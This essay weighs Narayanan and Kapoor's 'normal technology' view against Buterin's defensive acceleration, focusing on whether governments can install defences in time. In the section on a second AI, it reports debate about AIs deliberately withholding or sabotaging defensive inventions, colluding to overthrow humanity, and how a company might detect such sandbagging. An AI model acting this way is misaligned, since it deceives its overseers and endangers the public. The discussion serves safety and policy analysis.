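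Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence that society can cope from automated bug-finding. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of unexpected inputs into other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them for free. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and they paid for much of the tools' development. Software became safer without the government having to restrict the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models, which build on this work, should be treated more harshly.

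The analogy shows that a tool can be superhuman and public without causing a catastrophe. It is less convincing for AI agents because a fuzzer finds a flaw but leaves most of the attack to a person. By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves had written that agents can carry out cyberattacks on their own. They thought it plausible that this would shift the advantage to attackers, and called for urgent action. Software companies also have engineers to fix the flaws that fuzzers find, whereas a village school may have nobody to do similar work.

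### What resilience needs from government

Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems. They also want people to be rewarded for reporting flaws in more than just technology companies' products. They say the government has to make this happen by passing laws, providing funding, coordinating its agencies and building early-warning systems. The government also has to support organisations that can't defend themselves and send them information quickly. This involves many more people than nonproliferation, which they think the President could begin alone. For instance, the President could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive emergency powers over industry.

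The list covers noticing a problem, obtaining power and money, and carrying out the response. It includes little about correcting mistakes, an area in which Marchant and Stevens found American law especially unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that American state capacity has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a decision, such as a committee vote or a lawsuit. They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. Even where their camp and its opponents agree, as on transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. The closest example they gave was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks.

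They propose repairing ordinary policymaking. They admit this is hard, but think it would help with every later technology as well as AI, and would be good for democracy. They are recommending this repair, not predicting it. They write that policymakers can either "get their act together" or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. They say that work on resilience is starting in many industries, but give little reason to expect Congress to join in. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that would work on these problems. They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said that institutions need "serious reforms".

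The 2025 claim that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions is less reassuring than it sounds, because making Congress and the federal agencies work well may be harder than passing a drastic law, even though it wouldn't take away anyone's freedom. It is also urgent, because dangerous capabilities may reach the public long before a federal agency can finish a major rule. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) wrote in *Load-Bearing* that AI use in American critical infrastructure was already outpacing the ability to protect against its risks.

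Marchant and Stevens suggest a faster route through "soft law", such as codes of conduct and private standards, which avoid federal rule-making. This would depend on companies behaving well voluntarily, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say they overestimated how far AI companies would do so. National self-interest might be a better motive, since Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive lead over other countries.

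The recommendation could be right even if governments are unlikely to follow it. If restrictions gain only a few months, somebody still has to strengthen the hospitals. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that weak government makes extraordinary measures more tempting, so they expect the policy they oppose to be adopted if American policymaking doesn't improve.

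## Defensive acceleration and who would deploy the defences

Buterin wants many of the same defences as Narayanan and Kapoor, but he trusts central authorities less than they do. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the aim is technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others).

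Buterin defends the combination by asking what happens when people drop part of it. If they speed up everything and ignore defence, attacking stays easy, which leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of someone taking permanent power by offering protection. If they build defences but put a central authority in charge of them, that authority may be the source of the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. A school that already had air filters didn't depend on the WHO getting this right. If people hold technology back altogether, they lose its benefits, and anyone who ignores the restrictions gets ahead.

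He also thinks free societies do better where defence is easy. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, he gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its unusually liberal government while the Nazis surrounded it. He would like technology to give everyone that kind of protection.

Defensive acceleration spares governments the difficult job of judging which AI developers deserve trust. But unlike a natural defence such as the Alps, filters in a school have to be installed by someone.

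### Viruses, hacking and persuasion

In *AI 2027*, the biological weapons spread quietly until a chemical spray sets them off, and drones hunt down the survivors. In his response to the scenario, Vitalik Buterin argues that technologies already in development would make such a clean victory much less likely.

Ventilation, filters and UVC (a kind of ultraviolet light that destroys viruses) would remove much of what people breathe out indoors. With automatic tests, people would learn within hours that they had caught something. Other sensors would read the genetic sequences of whatever is in the environment, including viruses nobody has seen before. PCR tests can't do this because they detect only sequences scientists already know. Better vaccines and similar treatments would strengthen people's immune systems. Buterin thinks that with enough sensors in place, a virus could hardly spread worldwide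 unnoticed, even if the attacker used several agents dangerous only in combination.

He admits that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. In the least developed part of his argument about physical attacks, he says only that neither would give the AI a sudden victory and that defences against them are easier to imagine.

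His view of computer security is more unusual. Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, whereas many professionals think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly as they come to light. The reason, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's fuzzers, is that software developers have the tools too, so they can run them on every new version and fix the flaws before release. They could also use AI to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification (formal verification). Some flaws would survive, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want and companies making unimportant software would rather add features than make it safer. Buterin thinks neither problem has to affect the systems that keep people alive.

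His evidence, a falling trend in bug rates from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, is weak. He has a better argument from the scenario's own assumptions. If 100 million copies of a superintelligence can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. That seems right about what is possible, but someone would still have to install the secure code on equipment such as a hospital's fifteen-year-old scanner.

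Persuasion matters because an AI might convince people that they don't need defences, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. Buterin would give individuals an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and warns them when something is trying to manipulate them. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does a simple version of this by scanning messages on the user's phone. Buterin accepts that getting such tools to everyone within a few years would be very difficult, so he would settle at first for reaching politicians, civil servants and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs when they make decisions.

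Buterin says that defences for more than a small group of enthusiasts depend on three preconditions:

- Local bodies, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Better computer security would help protect against hacking, and personal AIs would help protect against persuasion. Local control is a political choice, and Buterin thinks it could go either way, since some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones. A national government could help by letting towns run their own sensors and by paying for equipment from several suppliers. This would cost more than one national contract and be harder to coordinate. It would also need some technical oversight,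 because if every town bought the same hackable sensor, the same attack could work on all of them.

### How many people the defences have to reach

Buterin's case against the virus attack rests partly on multiplying the effects of several defences. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, prompt testing and quarantine 3-fold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, which together make an 18-fold cut. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. An outbreak dies out if the average number of people each infected person infects stays below 1. R0 is that average when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An 18-fold cut would reduce an R0 of 15, about the middle of the usual range for measles, to 0.83.

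This assumes that the measures reach everyone. A simplified calculation, which Buterin doesn't make himself, shows what happens when they don't. Suppose that each measure reaches a share c of the population, that the three work independently, and that people mix evenly. A measure that cuts transmission by a factor f wherever it is in use then removes c(1 − 1/f) of all transmission, so the new rate of spread is:

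R = R0 × (1 − c(1 − 1/4)) × (1 − c(1 − 1/3)) × (1 − c(1 − 1/1.5))

At half coverage, the three brackets are 0.625, 0.667 and 0.833, which multiply to 0.347. Half the coverage therefore gives a cut of slightly less than 3-fold, far less than 18-fold. The table compares a disease like measles with one that has an R0 of 2.5, roughly that of the original strain of Covid.

| Share reached by each measure | Spread if R0 is 15 | Spread if R0 is 2.5 |
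|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| 97% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.14 |

About 45% coverage is enough to stop the Covid-like disease, but the measles-like one requires about 97%. A government might reach 45% by installing filters in schools, offices and public transport and subsidising them for anyone who wants one. To reach 97%, it would have to install them in nearly every building in the country, including those whose owners refuse, and then check that they still work.

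Partial coverage would still do some good. Without any defences, one case of the measles-like disease leads to 3,375 new cases in the third round of infection. With half coverage, it leads to about 140. The slower spread could allow more time to make a vaccine. It might also be enough to deter the attack, which is Buterin's more modest aim.

The result depends heavily on how much each defence cuts transmission. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin suggested that air filtering could bring an R0 of 18 down to nine "or even less", so it might only halve transmission. In that case, the measles-like disease would keep spreading even with full coverage, with a reproduction number of 1.7, while the coverage needed to stop the Covid-like disease would rise only to about 52%. But Buterin says his figures are far from the theoretical limit, and better technology could improve them.

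Assuming independent coverage is also optimistic. If the same half of the population had all three measures and the other half had none, the measles-like disease would have a reproduction number of about 7.9 instead of 5.2. And people don't mix evenly, so a virus could keep circulating in a poor district without filters while the rest of the city was safe.

Quarantine also depends on what people do once a virus is detected. In his January post, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which about 60% of people wear a mask when their pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months because heavy air filtering is already in place. The same arithmetic makes his story plausible for many diseases, since if filters cut transmission 4-fold everywhere and 60% of people follow the rules, the outbreak dies out as long as R0 is below about 6.7.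 But in this story someone installed the filters years earlier, and people can afford to stay at home.

### Who installs them, and who pays

Buterin relies on the second-strongest AI to install the defences by 2030, since he accepts that many of them would be unrealistic on that timescale today. A robot may fit a filter in ten minutes, but it needs permission to enter the flat. Someone also has to pay for the electricity, replace the filter when it clogs and decide what to do about landlords who refuse. In most countries, handling these problems means having building codes, housing inspectors and a public budget. Buterin doesn't propose making the measures compulsory. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that many useful ones require "zero authoritarianism and maybe at most $5 billion of government money", and complained that they weren't happening.

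Five billion dollars is about 60 cents for each person in the world. It could pay for a lot of research and testing, and Buterin was talking partly about getting the technologies ready, but it would not be enough to install them in the world's classrooms and buses.

Some of the money so far has come from luck. In 2021, Buterin received a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. He gave much of it to a Covid relief group in India, expecting the group to raise $25 million at most, but it sold the coins for about $470 million. The group spent more than half on Covid relief and on improving Indian medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, which supports open-source work on airborne disease, including air filtering, early detection and better masks. Balvi is a good example of what one donor can do without waiting for a government, but a health ministry can't base its plans on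 the price of a cryptocurrency.

Public goods such as clean air benefit people who haven't paid for them, so companies often can't make enough money by providing them. Buterin points out that d/acc makes this problem worse, because many ordinary business models depend on the central control that d/acc tries to avoid. He has spent years on ways to fund public goods, including quadratic funding, in which a shared pot tops up small donations so that the number of donors matters more than their wealth. In the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations therefore receives $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation receives $100.

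Critics say that this rewards popularity, so apps that people see every day beat the obscure software that everything else depends on. Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models learn to answer the many questions the jurors have no time for. Both methods divide money that somebody else has provided. A government could use them to spend a resilience budget without choosing every project itself, but a legislature would have to approve the budget first.

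The defences might also pay for themselves. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has published a d/acc scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, with contributions from Buterin and a dozen others. The institute presents it as a plausible future by 2035 and a starting point for criticism, without predicting or endorsing it.

In passages that a reader quotes beneath the launch post, communities build resilience largely because it makes money. They install solar panels and batteries that earn income by helping to stabilise the electricity grid and can run on their own during a blackout. The most successful projects stay connected to the grid because selling it services pays for their development. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture and guarantee a minimum supply of food. Scientists spread their careers across universities,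 open-source projects, prediction markets and companies to depend less on any one institution. Institutions in these passages mostly respond to prices, without anyone having to order them to prepare.

The same reader doubts some of the economics. Batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity, and growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient. Even if prices fall, the model suits electricity better than viruses. Owners can make money from a battery every day, even without a blackout, but an air filter produces nothing they can sell, although an employer might recover some of the cost through fewer sick days.

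The scenario also includes "Resilience Inequality", in which rich communities can afford backup power for several days and poorer ones remain exposed. This is unfair in a blackout, but the rich town's batteries still work. With an infectious disease, the lack of defences in poorer places makes the rich town less safe too, because the virus keeps arriving from them. A government that left installation to the market would therefore have to pay for defences in the places the market missed.

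### Whether a friendly second AI would exist

Much of Buterin's case depends on a rival AI that is nearly as capable as the leader and willing to help. In 2024 he acknowledged that the leader could pull away. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, but if improvement speeds up, the ratio grows. For example, a leader that is six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival if AI doubles in capability every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

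In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, that more time would help, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. He also agrees that building a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward, and would prefer countries to govern AI development together.

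Kokotajlo objects that nobody suitable would be left to prepare the defences. In the scenario's worse ending, people don't learn to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. He imagines the leading American company absorbing or defeating its rivals in 2028. The Chinese AI is nearly as strong, but it is also misaligned because its makers raced just as hard. He expects a six-month gap behind the leader to be too long for the defenders, and says he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months. But he thinks a company that made the effort to make its AI trustworthy would fall more than three months behind.

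The same problem affects Buterin's defence against persuasion. A president who wants a second opinion on the leading AI's advice could ask the Chinese system but wouldn't trust it, and Kokotajlo says the president would be right not to. He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario that included who would build the defensive AIs and when. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck, because nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

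Kokotajlo also doubts that good defences would be enough to win. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin hopes mainly for deterrence, so the two disagree less than it seems. Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, but thinks humanity would be in a grim position by then anyway.

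Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in the comments that the defensive technologies in *AI 2027* would have to come from AIs, and that the best AIs are all on the same side. If a better air filter threatened their plans, they could avoid inventing it, or they could design one that didn't work. He added that even hundreds of competing companies might not solve this problem, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

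Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, replied to the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead, though he hadn't read Buterin's essay. He noted that chatbots had drawn some people into delusions, and asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out again. He added that even after Covid, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences. These are only two examples, and the wider record of public investment in defences is more mixed. But this reply bears most directly on governments, because it would apply even if every AI were perfectly loyal.

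Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might take over, partly defended Buterin. He thought that an AI that deliberately held back defences might be caught. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50 more. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that the company in the scenario would make this much effort, and he wasn't sure how much it would help.

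Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, he said, quite possibly OpenAI would be doing none of them. Nobody would treat this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what a well-meaning company would do. Similarly, an AI could fund some impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that OpenAI probably would change if the government and nearly all of civil society demanded it, and that a company united in wanting defences would have similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried staff. They therefore disagree mainly about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time.

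Davidson also thinks a six-month lag is less serious than Kokotajlo does, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. If only one company makes a trustworthy AI, that AI can still do useful work under Buterin's plan even if it isn't the strongest. Davidson sees this as a reason not to merge the projects. Finnveden worries that no company will make a trustworthy AI, and that several misaligned AIs will agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that one of the AIs might betray the others in exchange for a deal with people, who could use their legal institutions to make a credible promise. Finnveden thought people would probably fail to offer such a deal even if it would save them.

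A government that wanted to keep Buterin's plan possible would have to act well before any attack. It could block mergers between the leading companies, buy AI from more than one of them, and make sure smaller developers could get enough computing power. The fictional government in *AI 2027* instead draws up plans to give OpenBrain its competitors' computers. Competition authorities know how to block a merger, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check that the rival left independent is trustworthy.

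### Liability and the soft pause

By January 2025, Buterin considered timing the best objection to his programme. Critics in AI safety told him that building defences was a good plan for the next fifty years, but that superintelligence might be only six years away. He therefore set out the regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

Buterin is wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. A failed California bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

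His first choice is liability, starting with the people who use an AI, because they decide what it does. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop or provide AI. He adds a less familiar group, the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would have to pay. This would give every laboratory, data centre and power company a reason to improve its security before an attack, without officials having to tell each one how.

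Liability is the closest Buterin comes to saying who should pay for the defences, and it would require relatively little new administration. A legislature would have to change the law, and courts would need enough technical expertise to trace an attack through a chain of hacked computers and decide who was responsible. The weak point is money, because a large cloud company can afford both better security and a heavy fine, but a village clinic can afford neither, and taxpayers would end up paying on behalf of a public hospital. Governments would have to help such places or exempt them, and an attacker could then go through the exempt ones. Buterin says that liability doesn't reach armed forces.

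If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would support what he calls a soft pause. Governments would gain the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Governments could begin by requiring owners to register industrial AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin's more advanced version puts a secure chip in each new machine, which keeps running only if it receives weekly digital signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military ties. The same signatures work for every machine, so nobody can keep one running without keeping them all running, which makes it hard for a country to exempt its army. The scheme would exclude consumer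 laptops, which is one reason he aims for less than 100%.

The soft pause would require far more of governments than liability does. Every country that makes advanced AI chips would have to require the lock, and inspectors would have to check factories and data centres. Older machines wouldn't have the lock. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, locked chips would take more than three years to reach 90% of the total, so governments would have to agree on the scheme long before the emergency.

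They would also have to trust the three bodies. Since a machine needs all three signatures, any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so to win some other concession. Because the pause is all or nothing, it would stop the AI that hospitals and banks depend on as well as the dangerous research. Officials would need very good evidence before they accepted that disruption. In the 2024 interview, Buterin praised the British government for learning to test AI models before regulating them heavily, so that it could act intelligently when the time came, but he wasn't sure there would be a clear warning.

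Buterin thinks the hardware treaty he favoured in July 2025 is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. Many of the technologies that protect hardware from hackers would also help inspectors verify a treaty. He expects people close to the military to push hard for an exemption and says governments must not allow it, but he doesn't say who could stop them.

He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. The defences have to be ready by then. A pause would also switch off most of the AI meant to install them, so people would have to do much of the work themselves.

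## The objection that both views assume too much of governments

Air filters, secure hospital software and a good liability law would all help against a hostile AI, but only if somebody puts them in place before the attack. Critics have made various parts of an objection that starts here. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In both views, people stay safe only if public bodies take certain measures in time.
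2. To take such a measure, a government has to notice the change, decide what to do, obtain legal power and money, carry the measure out, and correct it.
3. Governments have often done these things late or left some of them undone.
4. So both views are more optimistic than their forecasts about AI would justify by themselves.

Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread slowly, or with Buterin that air filters stop viruses, and still expect a disaster because they think nobody will buy the filters.

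Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute part of the first premise. In their account, hospitals and airlines have their own reasons to avoid unreliable AI, and ordinary checks such as financial controls would stop many bad decisions without new public measures. They would also shorten the list in the second premise, because a medicines agency already has most of the legal powers it would need.

Buterin would rather rely on towns and individuals than on national governments, though he accepts that protecting more than a few hobbyists takes local authorities of some kind. He mainly disputes the third premise, because how officials performed with pen and paper may be a poor guide to what they could do with very capable AI.

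Nobody in the debate denies that governments often respond late. A late response can still be good enough if people can recover from the first disaster, as with the limits on automated trading that followed the Flash Crash.

### Institutions that find out last

Scott Alexander and his colleagues on the *AI 2027* scenario answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their main disagreement is about speed. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and think this would remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But they also doubt that institutions control how people adopt AI.

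Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Before a hospital could use a tool such as the sepsis predictor, its medical director had to hold long meetings, pay the maker millions of dollars, hire people to install it and send doctors for training. A doctor can use a chatbot just by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether it has any red flags. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

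They write that this kind of use has "mostly bypassed institutions". If the hospital never buys the tool, no committee examines it, and a regulator who tracks hospital purchases won't see that it's being used. Having decades to respond doesn't help if nobody in charge has noticed the change.

The figures need some caution. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for doctors who sought a second opinion from a chatbot was only about 12%, so the two surveys almost certainly didn't ask similar doctors the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that many people who use AI don't use it much. Alexander and colleagues reply that hours of use are a poor measure of AI's importance. In 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have taken its tariff rates from a chatbot. The government denied this, but if it had happened, a single session would have been enough to set the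 rates.

Some of this evidence could weaken the objection. Alexander and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. If officials take up AI as casually as doctors do, governments may adapt faster than they appear to, although an agency doesn't learn how to test a chatbot by using one to draft memos.

Alexander and colleagues also worry that governments will wait for proof. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who saw how fast the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, from "base-raters", who thought that the world seldom changes so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Alexander and colleagues fear that this label will encourage governments to behave like the base-raters.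 They want governments to act on their best guess instead.

They would also start early even if the danger were 50 years away. They list four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. Governments had plenty of time to act on all four, so the list also supports the objection's third premise and is evidence against the hope that more time will be enough.

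Finally, Alexander and colleagues question whether spreading AI widely makes a country easier to protect. They ask whether a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money after an attack would find it easier to deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A few banks are easier to command, but a country with many separate systems copes better when one of them fails. Narayanan and Kapoor care mostly about this resilience. Alexander and colleagues have a point wherever a government has to direct the response itself, for example by stopping the sale of a dangerous material everywhere at once.

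### Governments that lose the job

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more pessimistic about institutions. In the third part of the foundation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), which predates *AI as Normal Technology*, he imagines what would happen if AI kept improving and the American government hardly changed.

In this story, AI creates more economic activity than regulators can track, and some agencies receive so many requests that they in effect stop working. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. New medicines wait in a backlog at the drugs regulator, so patients turn to grey markets and states pass laws to get round the approval process. People who can afford it move to private arbitration, private schools and guarded neighbourhoods.

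Hammond's real example is taxis, which cities regulated, often badly, until ride-sharing apps arrived. In New York, taxis' share of trips then fell from about 90% to 10% in five years. Competing companies took over much of a public commission's work by tracking drivers and letting passengers rate them.

This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they expect existing regulators to use the decades that slow diffusion gives them. In Hammond's story, regulators lose their authority during those decades. Cities in the story have many of Buterin's defences, such as testing waste water for engineered viruses and scanning the sky for drones. But the cities have become private company towns, and few people without private security dare to leave them.

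Hammond calls these predictions "informed speculation", and they assume AI that matches people at most tasks by 2029. They mainly concern the United States. He expects countries with ministerial systems and high public trust to reform their civil services, so he is predicting that particular institutions will fail, not government in general.

Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) argues that, to keep up, bureaucracies would need "firmware-level" reforms to how they hire, buy things, make rules and organise their agencies. Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt was president. Hammond also warns against slowing the government's own use of AI with extra layers of process and oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly worries that the state's authority "could hollow out" if criminals and companies get advanced AI before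 public institutions do. There is little research to settle the matter, and according to an article in Lawfare, few people have analysed how AI interacts with existing institutions at all.

### The same delays for defenders

Slow adoption looks much less reassuring when there is an attacker. A hospital that wants an AI tool to find flaws in its own software needs a budget, a purchasing process, a security review, someone to run the tool, and a quiet weekend when it can switch off the machines and fix them. Much the same hurdles delay its diagnostic software, and schools and water companies face them too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a criminal faces none of these hurdles.

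The delays that protect patients from faulty AI therefore also leave hospitals exposed to attacks. This argument relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how slowly organisations change, not on a forecast of superintelligence. It is at least as serious for Buterin, whose approach requires some defences to reach nearly everyone.

An attack can also begin as soon as one criminal is ready, and a criminal needs only one exposed hospital, so the defence isn't complete until every hospital is protected. If 1,000 hospitals share a flaw, and half of those still exposed fix it every three months, about 63 will still be exposed after a year.

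Attackers face some delays too, especially outside computing, where they need materials and practical skill. Nobody knows how long these delays are. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI.

A better reply is that hospitals don't have to adopt every defence themselves. Of the four protections against phishing that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, only staff training has to happen one hospital at a time. Suppliers can improve email filters, browsers and operating systems for all their customers at once.

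Automatic software updates are the clearest case. The maker sends out a fix for a flaw, and each machine checks that the fix is genuine and installs it, perhaps overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor say that digital products can reach billions of devices at once but that adoption still takes time, because people have to change their habits. An update that runs in the background doesn't require anyone to change their habits. If it reached 940 of the 1,000 hospitals in its first week, it would do as much as the hospitals managed by themselves in a year.

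Buterin imagines something similar for biology in a story set in 2042, where an update that lets people's pocket air testers detect a new virus is ready one day after scientists identify it. But this helps only people who already own a tester, and no update can install filters in classrooms.

Updates also miss many of the machines that matter most. Manufacturers stop supporting old equipment, and hospitals are reluctant to change the software on a scanner that works. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. Sending software to everyone at once is risky too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and an attacker who took over an update system like that could do far more damage.

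The fastest defences come from a few large suppliers, which is awkward for both views. Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience usually means exercising control at the lowest possible level, and Buterin's plan fails if one AI can switch off everyone's defences at once.

The argument about shared delays is therefore strong for old hospital equipment, power stations and buildings, but fairly weak for phones, browsers and email. Where it is strong, somebody has to pay to replace or protect the equipment, and for schools and public hospitals the payer is usually a government.

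### Prediction, condition or advice

How serious the objection is depends on what the two views assume. Imagine a town below a cracked dam. One resident says that the council will repair it, another that the town will be safe if the council repairs it, and a third that the council should repair it. If the council has neglected every other dam, the first resident is probably wrong. The second resident's claim is still true, but it gives no reason to expect that the town will be safe. The third resident's advice is still good, unless the council couldn't repair a dam even if it tried.

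Narayanan and Kapoor make all three kinds of statement: predictions, conditions and advice. At the start of their 2025 essay, they call "AI is normal technology" a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. They predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", which is partly a prediction about regulators, since regulation causes some of the slowness. Their condition is that adoption must not outpace the regulators, and their case for resilience is advice.

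"AI as Normal Technology" sometimes combines advice with a claim about what governments are able to do, as when it says of new high-stakes uses of AI that "we can and must regulate them". Its evidence that governments can do so is the response to the Flash Crash, which came late. By 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor conceded how weak American state capacity had become, they were mostly giving advice.

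Vitalik Buterin relies more on conditions, mainly his three preconditions. He also says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, as Kokotajlo expects. His chief prediction is that the second-strongest AI will be able to install the defences by 2030. His advice includes supporting Public AI, an initiative he thinks would give the people who run infrastructure the tools to act quickly. He calls his arguments speculative and describes making the world less vulnerable as "one path worth trying".

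The objection most damages Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions, because that claim is a prediction. It mainly shows that Buterin's conditions are hard to meet. To justify rejecting the advice, a critic would have to show either that governments couldn't follow it or that another policy would work better with existing governments.

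### Building capacity before choosing a forecast

A government doesn't have to know who is right about AI before it hires people who understand it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years.
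- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If all four are true, a government that waits for certainty will start too late. But Winter and Bullock also oppose writing detailed rules early, because governments have been "terrible" at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

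Winter and Bullock prefer measures that would help in almost any future. Companies would report the results of their safety tests, employees could warn officials of a danger without being punished, and agencies would test models and update legal definitions as the technology changed. Above all, governments would hire more experts than they need today. Winter and Bullock call this approach radical because they would spend almost without limit. They say even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth the money if it might improve such an important transition.

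People with different expectations support the idea. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) quotes Winter and Bullock in calling for "wise, capable institutions". The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. The centre wants governments to have more technical expertise, faster ways of revising policy and better foresight, including "specific, quantified projections". Winter and Bullock would probably trust the projections less.

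The joint statement in Asterisk is perhaps the best evidence that this advice doesn't depend on a particular forecast. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor both ask for more expertise in government, and both want governments to watch for a company whose AI is secretly improving very fast.

Asking a weak government to strengthen itself is somewhat circular. Winter and Bullock report that the EU and the United States are already struggling to fill important AI jobs. Private employers can pay salaries many times higher, American hiring procedures are outdated, and legislatures seem to feel little urgency. Better hiring may require new laws, but Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

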